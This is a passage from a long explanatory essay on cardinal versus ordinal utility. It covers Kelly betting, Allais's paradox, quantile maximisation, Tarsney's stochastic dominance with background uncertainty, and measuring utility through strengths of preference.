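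The same paper shows that the numbers an observer infers from a person's choices between gambles can depend on her circumstances as well as her tastes. Suppose someone averages log V but has a 90% chance of an outside option worth 2, which she can take after seeing how her gamble turned out. If she picks B and gets the outcome 1, she takes the outside option whenever it is available, which raises B's average from 0.90 to 1.21. A's average stays at 1.10 because she would never use the option there, so she now picks B. An observer who does not know about the option would infer a less risk-averse utility function. Curello and colleagues prove that access to an outside option always makes a person appear less risk-averse, and that an outside option could explain any observed fall in risk aversion. Choices therefore give only a lower bound on a person's underlying risk aversion, unless the observer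 knows what outside options she has.

### The Kelly bet

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a rule for deciding how much to bet. In a bet at even odds, the bettor either gains or loses her stake. If she stakes a share s of her wealth W, she ends up with W(1 + s) if she wins, which has probability p, and W(1 − s) if she loses.

Her expected wealth is W(1 + (2p − 1)s). With p = 0.6 this is W(1 + 0.2s), which rises with s all the way to s = 1, so someone who maximises expected wealth stakes everything. The expected logarithm of her wealth is

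log W + p log(1 + s) + (1 − p) log(1 − s).

Expected log wealth is highest where its slope in s is zero. This happens when p/(1 + s) = (1 − p)/(1 − s), which gives s = 2p − 1. With p = 0.6, she stakes 20%. As winning becomes more certain, the best stakes under the two objectives converge. To maximise expected log wealth, she stakes 80% when p = 0.9 and 98% when p = 0.99. When p = 1, the outcome is known and she stakes everything under either objective.

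Over ten such bets at p = 0.6, a person who always stakes everything has an expected final wealth of 6.2 times her starting wealth, but she has a 99.4% chance of finishing with nothing and a 0.6% chance of finishing with 1,024 times her starting wealth. A person who stakes 20% each time has an expected final wealth of only 1.48 times her starting wealth, but if she wins six of the ten bets, the average number, she finishes with 1.22 times what she had. Both prefer more money to less, so they rank final amounts the same way, and we cannot use that ranking to determine which of them is betting correctly.

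The logarithm has no finite value at zero wealth, but we can treat it as minus infinity there. A log bettor therefore refuses any bet that could lose everything, however small the chance and however large the prize. This violates the continuity axiom, so expected log wealth fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem only if zero wealth is not a possible outcome.

Haghani and Dewey (2016) tested this bet experimentally in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. They gave participants $25 each and 30 minutes to bet on a coin that landed heads 60% of the time, told them about the bias, and paid them their final balance by cheque. Viswanathan (2016) reports in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* that many participants staked more than the Kelly share, and some staked everything they had in the game.

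Viswanathan shows that this can be rational even for someone who maximises expected log wealth, because she may own money outside the game. If she has $100 elsewhere, her total wealth is $125, so on a single flip she should stake 20% of that, or $25, which is her whole balance in the game. Without outside money she should stake $5. When outcomes were known, the gardener could add any large enough constant to her profits before taking logs without changing her choice. Here, adding $100 multiplies the best stake by five.

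### Payoffs when the probabilities are unknown

Transformations also matter when nobody has settled on probabilities. Suppose the payoff V of an action depends on the weather. Action x gives 1 in rain and 9 in sunshine, y gives 9 in rain and 1 in sunshine, and z gives 4 in both. A coin flip between x and y has an expected payoff of 5 in either weather, so it dominates z, and z cannot maximise expected V whatever the chance of rain. If we replace V with its natural log, the coin flip averages 1.10 and z gives 1.39, so z is the best action when rain and sunshine are equally likely.

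Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove a general version in *The comparative statics of dominance*. If we apply a strictly increasing concave function to the payoffs in each state of the world, every action that no mixture of actions dominated before remains undominated, and others may join them. Strictly increasing convex functions can only shrink the set of undominated actions. Apart from turning all payoffs into constants, no other transformation that treats the actions alike is guaranteed to do either in every finite problem. Concavity matters only because a mixture's payoffs have to be averaged. If only single actions can dominate, strictly increasing functions leave the set unchanged, as with Neussel and Stein's efficient options.

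A change in payoffs can also alter a risk-averse person's choice even when it preserves the ranking of the actions and the gaps between them in each kind of year. Suppose a safer investment pays 4 euros in a bad year and 5 in a good year, while a riskier one pays 2 and 9. A tax then takes 1 euro from both in a bad year, and a subsidy adds 1 euro to both in a good year, so the safer investment pays 3 or 6 and the riskier one pays 1 or 10. If a good year has a 60% chance, the riskier investment's expected payoff is 1.6 euros higher both before and after the change. But someone who maximises the expected logarithm of money switches from the riskier investment to the safer one. The riskier investment scores higher before the change, at 1.60 against 1.52, and the safer one scores higher afterwards, at 1.51 against 1.38.

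Whitmeyer's *Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) gives the exact conditions under which such a change can only move a risk-averse person towards the safer of two actions, whatever her probabilities and utility function. The riskier action must pay no more than before in bad states, and the safer action must pay no less than before in good states. A third condition limits how much the riskier action's lead in good states can grow relative to the safer action's lead in bad states. The tax and subsidy meet all three conditions, so they could not have moved any risk-averse person towards the riskier action.

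### Mixed strategies in games

In a pure equilibrium of a game, each player takes a definite action and none can gain by switching alone. Players compare known outcomes, so increasing transformations of their payoffs preserve every pure equilibrium, as *Representing Strategic Games and Their Equilibria in Many-Valued Logics* (2016) notes. In a mixed equilibrium, players choose at random, with probabilities that leave the others nothing to gain by switching, so the equilibrium depends on average payoffs. Suppose one player hides a ball in the left or right box and another looks in one box. The seeker gets 4 for finding it on the left, 1 for finding it on the right and 0 for missing it, while the hider gets 1 if the seeker misses and 0 otherwise. The hider must make the seeker indifferent between the boxes, so she hides the ball on the left with probability q, where 4q = 1 − q, which gives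 20%. If we square the seeker's payoffs, the condition becomes 16q = 1 − q, and q falls to about 6%. Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considers transformations that act on each player's payoff separately at each combination of actions. He proves that only affine ones preserve the equilibria of every game, although the added constant may depend on what the other players do.

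### Do people satisfy the axioms?

The theorem applies only to someone whose ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms, and many people's rankings don't. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that is now the standard example. In the first, a person chooses between 1 million for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she chooses between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 5 million in the second.

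Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. If she maximises expected utility, taking the sure million implies

0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀.

Her second choice implies the reverse inequality, so no utility function fits both choices, whatever numbers it assigns to the outcomes. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of 1 million. The second choice differs only in replacing this with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. By independence, this shared part should not affect which option she prefers.

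The economist Robert Murphy, defending the Austrian view in Mises Wire, objected that everyday experience falsifies the axioms. Friedman, in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, agrees that it does but thinks this is the wrong test. Cardinal utility gives us some knowledge of how people choose between uncertain outcomes, and he argues that ordinal utility gives us none, so cardinal utility is the better tool despite its flaws. The objection also does not apply to an optimiser built to maximise an average of finite utilities, because its ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms by construction.

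Murphy also objected that utility cannot be an underlying quantity that governs choices if it is unique only up to affine transformations. Friedman replies that physicists can work in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and nobody concludes that temperature isn't real. Murphy pointed out that temperature has an absolute zero, but physicists can also use a scale that puts zero elsewhere, as long as they remember where absolute zero lies on it. Friedman also accepts that Hicks's appeal to Occam's razor would favour ordinal utility if cardinal utility had no advantages, but he considers its use under uncertainty an advantage.

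A ranking can sometimes settle a choice under uncertainty, so Friedman's claim that it gives no knowledge of such choices is too strong. If one gamble is at least as likely as another to reach each level of V, and more likely to reach some level, then it has a higher expected V, expected log V and expected exp V.

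## The view that a ranking can suffice even under uncertainty

The objectives V, log V and exp V led to different choices between gambles because the optimiser averaged them. Some decision rules use the probabilities of a gamble's outcomes without averaging, and an increasing transformation of V leaves their choices unchanged. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, studied two such rules. One maximises a chosen quantile of V, such as the median, and the other maximises the chance that V exceeds a chosen level. He claimed only that a rational person could follow these rules, not that they were better than expected utility.

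### Stochastic dominance

Gamble G stochastically dominates gamble H if G is at least as likely as H to reach each level of V and more likely to reach at least one. The full name is first-order stochastic dominance, for which *Max- and min-stability under first-order stochastic dominance* (2024) cites Quirk and Saposnik (1962) as an early source.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney, 2018) illustrates the definition with two tickets for a coin flip. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails. Both tickets offer a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the Tails ticket offers any chance of $2. The Tails ticket therefore dominates, even though the Heads ticket turns out better if the coin lands heads.

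Stochastic dominance has a close connection with expected utility. G is at least as likely as H to reach every level if and only if expected f(V) is at least as high under G as under H for every increasing f. To prove this for gambles with finitely many outcomes, let v₁ < v₂ < … < vₙ be all the levels that either gamble can produce. We can build f(V) up in steps from f(v₁), adding the step f(vₖ) − f(vₖ₋₁) whenever V reaches vₖ. Taking the average gives

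E[f(V)] = f(v₁) + Σ (f(vₖ) − f(vₖ₋₁)) P(V ≥ vₖ),

where the sum runs from k = 2 to n. The steps depend only on f and the probabilities only on the gamble. Since f is increasing, no step is negative, so a gamble that is at least as likely to reach every level has at least as high an average. If f is strictly increasing and the gamble is more likely to reach some level, its average is strictly higher.

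Conversely, suppose H is more likely than G to reach some level vₖ. Choose an f that rises by 1 between vₖ₋₁ and vₖ and by a tiny amount at every other step. The large step then outweighs all the others, so H has the higher expected f(V).

The table shows how likely the gambles A, B and C are to reach each level.

| Gamble | At least 1 | At least 3 | At least 6 | At least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
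| A (3 for sure) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (1 or 6, equal odds) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C (8 with probability 0.1, otherwise 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A is the most likely to reach 3, B is the most likely to reach 6, and only C can reach 8, so no gamble dominates another. The theorem implies this too, because each gamble had the highest average under one of the three objectives.

Almost nobody objects to rejecting dominated gambles. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of rational choice that permits choosing one, even among theories that give up some of the expected-utility axioms. But dominance leaves many pairs of gambles unranked.

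### Maximising a quantile

To find the τ-quantile of a gamble, where τ is between 0 and 1, we list the outcomes from worst to best and add up their probabilities until the total reaches τ. The value of V at that outcome is the quantile, and the median is the 0.5-quantile. A quantile maximiser picks a τ and always chooses the gamble with the highest τ-quantile.

If f is strictly increasing, the τ-quantile of f(V) is f applied to the τ-quantile of V. The transformation does not change the order of the outcomes or their probabilities, so the cumulative probability reaches τ at the same outcome. Since f also preserves the order of different gambles' τ-quantiles, the choice between gambles stays the same.

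| τ | Quantile of A | Quantile of B | Quantile of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 0.7 | 3 | 6 | 1 | B |
| 0.95 | 3 | 6 | 8 | C |

With τ = 0.7, the three quantiles are 1.10, 1.79 and 0 under log V, and about 20, 403 and 2.7 under exp V, so B has the highest quantile in each case.

B has no unique median, because its cumulative probability reaches exactly 0.5 at the outcome 1, and any number from 1 to 6 splits the gamble in half. The usual convention takes the lowest such number. Taking the highest also preserves the invariance, although B then has the higher median. Statisticians often take the midpoint, which breaks the invariance. B's midpoint is 3.5 under V, above A's 3, but 0.90 under log V, below A's 1.10.

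A quantile maximiser can make the same three choices as the optimisers that averaged log V, V and exp V if τ is varied. An expected-utility maximiser's attitude to risk depends on the spacing of the utilities, while a quantile maximiser's depends on τ. Manski calls one gamble riskier than another if it is no more likely to reach any level up to some point and no less likely to reach any level beyond it. C is riskier than B by this definition, and B is riskier than A. He proves that a person with a higher τ is at least as willing to take the riskier of two gambles. This holds even for people who rank the outcomes differently.

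The other rule in Manski's paper, which he traces to Harald Cramér in 1930, maximises the chance of exceeding a critical level. A person who needs more than 5 chooses B, and one who needs more than 7 chooses C. Transforming V leaves these choices unchanged as long as we transform the critical level too. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1951 that this rule is a case of expected utility, with a utility of 1 above the critical level and 0 otherwise.

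Both rules produce too many ties. Suppose a median maximiser likes juice best, then tea, then water. She is indifferent between "80% juice, 20% tea" and "80% juice, 20% water", since the median is juice in both, yet the gamble with tea dominates. Manski's remedy is a sequence of quantiles, each breaking the ties left by those before it. A 0.1-quantile would break this tie in favour of the gamble with tea.

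### Why the choice comes down to quantiles

Chambers (2009), in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions*, proves that quantiles are the only single-number summaries of a gamble that satisfy three conditions. Rescaling V must rescale the summary by the same function, a gamble that dominates another must never have a lower summary, and the summary must satisfy a continuity condition. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, show that the first condition alone singles out quantiles if it covers all continuous increasing functions, including those with flat stretches.

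The start of their proof shows why an average fails. Suppose a rule values B at 3.5, between its outcomes of 1 and 6. Some increasing function f leaves 1 and 6 unchanged but moves 3.5 to 4. Applying f to B's outcomes gives B again, so the rule must still value it at 3.5. But if the value transforms as V does, it must become 4. The rule must therefore value B at 1 or 6.

Next, suppose that V is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the rule assigns this gamble the value p. By applying a suitable increasing function to V, we can produce any bounded gamble whose possible values have no gaps. The rule must assign the new gamble the value of that function at p, which is the new gamble's p-quantile. So p determines the value of every gamble of this kind, and the rest of the proof extends the result to gambles with gaps.

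Fadina and colleagues derive a similar result for preferences. Suppose a person's ranking of gambles is complete and transitive, depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, and treats every gamble as exactly as good as some sure outcome. If the ranking also stays the same under every continuous increasing transformation of the outcomes, she must either be indifferent between all gambles or rank them by a quantile, preferring either higher or lower values of it. The result doesn't apply to stochastic dominance, which leaves some gambles unranked. It doesn't apply to the critical-level rule either, because no sure outcome is exactly as good as a 50% chance of exceeding the level.

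These results take the probabilities as given. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, uses five axioms to derive both τ and a person's probabilities from that person's choices. Under the central axiom, every action has a pivotal event. Changing the outcomes outside this event doesn't affect the person's choices, as long as no outcome moves from above the pivotal event's outcome to below it, or the reverse. For τ strictly between 0 and 1, the axioms determine both τ and the probabilities uniquely.

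Simple bets would not reveal those probabilities. If a median maximiser thinks rain has a 30% chance and snow a 20% chance, she is indifferent between a prize for rain and the same prize for snow, because the median outcome is no prize either way. Rostek's method adds a third event to both bets. If fog has a 25% chance, and only one of the three can happen, a prize for rain or fog has a 55% chance and a prize for snow or fog 45%. She now prefers the bet that includes rain.

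Rostek recommends quantiles for outcomes that come only in ranked categories, such as grades from A to F. We can find a quantile such as the median grade without giving the grades numbers, whereas computing an average requires numbers, and the choice of numbers could determine which option looks best.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Maximin chooses the action with the best worst outcome, so it selects A. Maximax chooses the action with the best possible outcome, so it selects C. An increasing transformation f leaves both rules' choices unchanged, because the lowest value of f(V) is f of the lowest value of V, and the same is true of the highest. Rostek treats them as the quantile rules with τ = 0 and τ = 1. Both rules are extreme because their choices depend on which outcomes are possible but not on how likely they are, so a maximin agent, as Rostek remarks, would never drive a car.

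Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that takes a weighted average of the worst and best values. This rule is not ordinal, because it averages values. With equal weights, the scores of A, B and C are 3, 3.5 and 4.5 under V, so C wins. Under log V they are 1.10, 0.90 and 1.04, so A wins.

Minimax regret also depends on the numbers. Regret is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action chosen, and the rule picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose only A and B are available, and B gives 1 in rain and 6 in sunshine.

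| | Regret in rain | Regret in sunshine | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, measured by V | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B, measured by V | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A, measured by log V | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B, measured by log V | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

Minimax regret picks B under V and A under log V. Its choice depends on the numbers because it compares the step from 1 to 3 with the step from 3 to 6, as an average with equal odds does. It uses no probabilities, so a rule doesn't need probabilities to depend on the numbers.

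### What a quantile leaves out

The main objection to quantile rules is that they ignore how good or bad the rest of the gamble is. With τ = 0.7, B is worth 6 and A is worth 3. If we replace B's outcome of 1 with a catastrophe, B is still worth 6, and the person still accepts a 50% chance of the catastrophe. If we raise C's outcome of 8 to 8 million, C is still worth 1. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) uses the term "locality" for this property, meaning that the quantile does not change when probability is moved around entirely above it or entirely below it.

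Rostek replies that ignoring extremes can be an advantage. A few rare and very large values can dominate an average, and some distributions have quantiles but no average. Some organisations also care more about how often they succeed than about their average result. Gilbert, Weng and Xu note that service firms generally want to satisfy most of their customers, rather than to satisfy customers on average, and that Amazon reports optimising the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services.

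Rostek also argues that a rule that ignores distances is harder to manipulate. Suppose a planner asks 11 citizens how dense a highway network should be, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets the density at the mean of their answers. A citizen who wants 0.52 and expects the others to average 0.5 does best to answer 0.72, which brings the expected mean to 0.52. If the planner uses the median instead, she cannot gain by exaggerating. In Rostek's simulations, the median gives higher expected welfare than the mean. This supports using the median to combine people's reports, but it is a weaker argument for using it to evaluate one person's gamble, where nobody is exaggerating the outcomes.

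The objection holds even if, as an ordinalist might also reply, "how bad" has no meaning beyond a place in the ranking. A 0.7-quantile maximiser disregards a 50% chance of catastrophe, even though catastrophe ranks below every other outcome. She could choose a lower τ, but at any τ above 0 she would still disregard a catastrophe whose probability is below τ. Manski's sequence of quantiles doesn't help either, because the later quantiles only break ties, and B beats A at 0.7. Rostek concedes that people should not use the rule when they are concerned about the spread of outcomes.

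A quantile maximiser can also fail to follow her own plans. Suppose a median maximiser has a 60% chance of reaching a second stage and otherwise gets 1. At the second stage she can take 3 for sure or a gamble that gives 6 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise. She plans to take the 3, because the gamble would give her only a 36% chance of 6 overall, with a median of 1. But if she reaches the second stage, the gamble's median is 6, so she takes the gamble. *Static and Dynamic Quantile Preferences* develops a version of quantile maximisation that avoids such reversals. It adds the utility of the present period to a discounted quantile of what follows, which makes the spacing between utility levels matter again.

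### Do people choose this way?

De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Do people maximize quantiles?*, compared quantile maximisation with expected utility in a two-part experiment. Participants first chose between pairs of lotteries, and the researchers fitted both models to each person's choices. Participants then selected a decision rule from a menu. The quantile model outperformed expected utility for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on the metric. Most participants were risk-averse under both models, and women were more risk-averse than men.

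So quantile maximisation is a serious rival to expected utility as a description of behaviour, but whether it describes a majority depends on how de Castro and colleagues measure success. The participants it fits better may still have had strengths of preference, since a person can have them and use a simple rule for lotteries.

In a later experiment on investment portfolios, de Castro, Galvao, Kim and colleagues compared quantile maximisation with mean-variance theory, which ranks portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns. The results favoured mean-variance theory when grouped by participant and quantile maximisation when grouped by task. The quantile model predicted choices better except when the differences between the lotteries were hard to assess.

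Quantile maximisation does not explain the Allais choices, however, because strictly preferring the sure million requires a τ of at most 0.01, while strictly preferring the 10% chance of 5 million requires a τ above 0.9. Manski thought it quixotic to expect any model this simple to explain such varied behaviour.

### Dominance with an uncertain background

Tarsney proposes that a person may choose any option that no other option stochastically dominates. This rule seems far too permissive, because it allows her to choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. But Tarsney argues that it becomes much more demanding for someone who cares about the total value in the world and is very uncertain what that total will be.

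Suppose an action saves two lives or causes one death, with equal probability, and the alternative is to do nothing. On their own, neither option dominates the other. Now add an uncertain background value, measured in lives, that is independent of the choice and its result. For any level x, the gamble raises the total from below x to at least x if it succeeds and the background lies within two units below x. It lowers the total from at least x to below x if it fails and the background lies within one unit above x. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble dominates if, for every x, the background is more likely to lie in the two units below x than in the one unit above. This holds if the background is spread out so evenly that its probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within three units.

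Tarsney's Upper Bound Theorem generalises this. For each option, we add up its leads in the probability of reaching each payoff level, over all the levels where it is ahead. We then divide one option's total by the other's. The gamble above is ahead by 0.5 over two units and behind by 0.5 over one unit, so its ratio is 2. An option's ratio is above 1 exactly when it has the higher expected payoff. That option dominates if its ratio exceeds the largest factor by which the background density changes within the range of the options' payoffs. As the background spreads out, this factor approaches 1, so dominance agrees with expected value in more cases.

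In Tarsney's numerical example, the background has a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of its centre and its tails fall off exponentially. An action causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p. Its expected value is positive when p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.25226.

The requirement is weaker for long shots. With the same background, a 1% chance of saving N lives dominates saving one life for sure only if N is at least 152, whereas expected value favours the gamble once N exceeds 100. If the chance is 0.5%, no number of lives is large enough. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because it lets people decline gambles on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. His Lower Bound Theorem shows that for any given background there is a probability below which no payoff is large enough, although this cut-off falls as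 the background spreads out.

The argument works only if the background is independent of the gamble's result. Suppose the action saves two lives when the background is above its centre and causes one death when the background is below it. The action then makes low totals more likely, so it no longer dominates.

It also needs the background's tails to fall off no faster than exponentially. A normal distribution with the same 95% range has thinner tails. With that background, the gamble with even odds fails to dominate only because of levels about 120 standard deviations below the centre. A person's obligations would therefore depend on beliefs about outcomes so unlikely that no evidence could distinguish between the two distributions. Someone who cares only about the difference she makes, and not about the total, has no background uncertainty.

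Tarsney acknowledges that dominance itself uses only a ranking, but his argument also needs numbers because the total is the sum of the background and the option's own payoff. He points out that these numbers can come from a ranking of combinations of background and payoff. If that ranking meets certain conditions, it determines the numbers up to the choice of a unit and two zero points.

But this ranking contains more information than a ranking of the option's payoffs alone. Suppose an action multiplies the world's value by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, instead of adding to it. The average multiplier is 1.05, which favours the action. But multiplying values adds their logarithms, and the average logarithm of the multiplier is negative, so doing nothing dominates the action if the background is sufficiently spread out on the log scale. Dominance with a large background therefore approximates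 a comparison of averages, and how the parts of an outcome combine determines which numbers are averaged.

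## The view that the size of a difference is real without risk

Many people think they can judge how much better one outcome is than another without imagining a gamble. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, quoted in Stafforini's *ordinal utility*, compares his reader's present situation (A) with the same situation plus an ant bite (B) and with a plunge into a pool of sulphuric acid (C). If preferences were only a ranking, the reader could say that she prefers A to B and B to C, but not that she prefers B to C more strongly than A to B. Ng finds it incredible that anyone could believe she is unable to make that comparison. The ranking alone cannot support it because the two gaps do not overlap.

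The economist Lionel Robbins raised the same difficulty while defending ordinalism. He could say that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings. The Mises Institute's *Utility Theory*, drawing on Lange, replies that choices demonstrate only rankings. But even if an observer can learn only Robbins's ranking from his choices, his judgement about the sizes of the differences could still be true.

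### From Pareto's remark to a theorem

The formal version of this view began with a remark in Pareto's *Manual*. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Pareto thought that a consumer can know whether she gains more satisfaction in moving from one combination of goods to another or from a third to a fourth. He set such comparisons aside as too imprecise for science. Lange took them up in 1934 and claimed that anyone who can make them has a cardinal utility function. Moscati (2012), in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, traces the modern notion of cardinal utility to the debate about these comparisons.

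Lange's proof was unsound, and a few comparisons do not always determine the numbers. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 for water, tea and coffee fit the judgement that the step from water to tea is larger than the step from tea to coffee. Utilities of 0, 2 and 3 also fit it, but they are not an affine transformation of the first set. *Determinateness of the Utility Function* (Basu, 1982) shows that comparisons of differences do yield a cardinal function if utility is continuous and the options form a connected set, such as all amounts of money between two limits.

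In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt proved a theorem from axioms about the comparisons themselves. Suppes and three colleagues published a later system in 1971. Systems of this kind require roughly the following, where x→w is the step from x to w:

- Any two steps are comparable in size, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If x→w is at least as large as z→y, then y→z is at least as large as w→x. A larger gain becomes a larger loss in reverse.
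- If x→y is at least as large as x′→y′, and y→z is at least as large as y′→z′, then x→z is at least as large as x′→z′.
- Every improvement larger than z→y contains a step from its starting point, and another to its end point, exactly as large as z→y.
- Enough equal improvements in a row will exceed any single improvement.

Under these axioms there is a utility function u such that x→w is at least as large as z→y if and only if

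u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

This function is unique up to affine transformations. To see why, suppose a person judges the steps from 0 to 100 euros, from 100 to 250 and from 250 to 475 to be equally large. Then u must give these four amounts evenly spaced values, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, and only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. By using shorter equal steps, we can determine the values in between as precisely as we like.

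Like utility from gambles, this function is only relatively cardinal. Applying exp to the four utilities gives 1, 2.72, 7.39 and 20.1, and each step multiplies the utility by 2.72. Comparing ratios of these numbers gives the same answers as comparing differences of the original ones. Baccelli and Mongin don't think this weakens the view, because u still represents strengths of preference within its format.

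### What choices reveal about steps

The economist Roy Allen objected in 1935 that only introspection could support comparisons of this kind. Suppes did not object to introspection but thought choices gave better evidence. In 1955 he and Muriel Winet imagined a housewife with a toaster and a waxer who can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she takes the waffle iron, they infer that the difference in utility between the toaster and the waffle iron is larger than the difference between the waxer and the blender. They also suggested finding out how much she would pay, or how long she would work, for each exchange.

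Each trade leaves her with two appliances, so she is choosing between two sure outcomes, "waffle iron and waxer" and "toaster and blender". Her choice shows which step is larger only if the value of a pair is the sum of the separate values. She then prefers w and z to x and y when u(w) + u(z) > u(x) + u(y), which is equivalent to u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z). But if a blender is worth more to her when she also has a toaster, because she uses both for breakfast, she may take the blender even though she would judge the step to the waffle iron larger. Baccelli and Mongin raise a similar problem for payments, which measure the steps only if the value of money does not depend on which appliance she has.

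Another proposal measures strength of preference by how often a person picks one option over another. The statistician Leonard Savage objected with the example of a boy who slightly favours a pony over an ordinary bicycle, and a better bicycle over the pony, but wavers over both choices. He never hesitates to pick the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If choice frequencies measured differences in utility, the two small differences involving the pony would have to add up to the large difference between the bicycles. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that choice frequencies cannot reveal strength of preference, although choices between trades can.

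### Additive separability

When an outcome has several parts whose values add up, an observer can compare the sizes of steps in value by looking at the trades a person would accept between the parts. A ranking is additively separable if it can be represented by a sum of utilities, one for each part. Suppose a person ranks combinations of this year's income x and next year's income y, in thousands of euros, by √x + √y. An observer who knows only which combinations she finds equally good can find changes in x that add equal amounts of utility.

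| Combination (x, y) | Equally good combination | Rise in x that makes up for y falling from 9 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 9) | (1, 4) | 0 to 1 |
| (1, 9) | (4, 4) | 1 to 4 |
| (4, 9) | (9, 4) | 4 to 9 |

Suppose g(x) + h(y) represents the same ranking. Then g(1) − g(0), g(4) − g(1) and g(9) − g(4) must all equal h(9) − h(4). Other losses of next year's income give further equal steps, so g(x) must be a√x + b and h(y) must be a√y + c, with the same multiplier a. The part utilities therefore share a unit, and only their zero points can vary separately.

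The total, however, remains ordinal. The function (√x + √y)² ranks all combinations the same way, although it turns totals of 3, 4 and 5 into 9, 16 and 25. This year's income has a scale because the person can trade it against next year's. She has nothing to trade the total against, so her choices among combinations cannot show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Likewise, of the shopper's three objectives for cheese and bread, only log x + log y is a sum of utilities for the two goods, but xy and (xy)² predict the same purchases.

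Wakker (1984), in *Cardinal Coordinate Independence for Expected Utility*, gives conditions under which a ranking has the form λ₁U(x₁) + … + λₙU(xₙ), where U is the same function for every part and the weights λ are non-negative. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous. If trade-offs in one part show that one step is larger than another, trade-offs in any other part that matters must not show the reverse. U is unique up to affine transformations if at least two parts matter, but only ordinal if just one does.

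These conditions imply that the person's preference between two combinations depends only on the parts where they differ. Preferences over complementary goods can violate this. For example, someone may prefer tennis balls to a football only if she also has a racket.

In Wakker's application to horse races, part i of a bet is the money it pays if horse i wins, and the weights are the bettor's subjective probabilities. Expected utility is therefore additively separable across possible events, and the same algebra applies when the parts are years or people. If a planner ranks distributions of income by a sum over people, we can find the common unit from the planner's trade-offs. But these trade-offs measure how the planner weighs one person's gain against another's, not how strong either person's own preference is.

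In 1937 Samuelson used time to measure the utility of income. He assumed that a person values an income stream x(t) at

∫ U(x(t)) e^(−πt) dt,

where π is the rate at which she discounts future utility. If she can save and borrow at interest rate r, she spreads her income so that U′(x(t)) is proportional to e^((π−r)t). For a given π, an observer who sees how she spreads it can therefore infer the slope of U up to a constant multiplier.

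A single payment would not be enough, because if she ranks payments of x at time t by U(x)e^(−πt), with U positive, then U(x)²e^(−2πt) gives the same ranking with a different utility function and twice the discount rate. According to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021), Samuelson doubted his own method because he considered cardinality an arbitrary assumption about how people think. In his procedure, people need a cardinal utility function only because they have to allocate income over time.

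### Is utility from gambles strength of preference?

After von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to measure utility with gambles, economists disagreed about whether the result measured strength of preference. According to *Cardinalist manifesto*, the wider debate over cardinal utility peaked in the early 1950s and was resolved in favour of ordinalism by the end of the decade.

One side relied on gambles with equal odds. Suppose a person chooses between "w on heads, z on tails" and "x on heads, y on tails". If she takes the first gamble, she gains the step from x to w on heads but loses the step from z to y on tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, it seems natural to choose by which step is larger. If she always does so, differences in her gamble utilities have the same order as her strengths of preference. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes wrote in 1955 that axioms like von Neumann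 and Morgenstern's suggest ways to test degrees of preference through behaviour.

The other side denied that the two quantities had to match. Savage warned against confusing gamble utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", as Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility*. In 1954 the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that the older economists and von Neumann and Morgenstern had measured utility by different operations, which could give different numbers. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Baumol went further and called von Neumann and Morgenstern's index "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense.

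Luce and Raiffa gave the decisive argument against treating differences in gamble utility as strengths of preference by definition. The axioms for gambles do not mention strength of preference, so rearranging an inequality between expected utilities cannot show that the differences measure it. For example, a person who finds tea as good as a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of water may still judge tea to be exactly halfway between the two. If water is at 0 and coffee at 1, tea is at 0.5 on her strength-of-preference scale but has a gamble utility of 0.6. She can still satisfy every axiom for gambles. She would keep her tea rather than flip a coin for coffee or water, although she judges the possible gain to be as large as the possible loss.

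*The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* states that if v measures a person's strength of preference and u is her gamble utility, then u = F(v) for some increasing function F. Such an F exists because both functions rank outcomes in the same order. The two sides disagree about whether F must be affine. If F is concave, as it is for the tea drinker, the person is more cautious than her strengths of preference alone would make her. Anyone who holds that strength of preference and gamble utility are the same quantity must explain why this extra caution is irrational, or why her judgement about the halfway point is mistaken.

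### Measuring both in the same people

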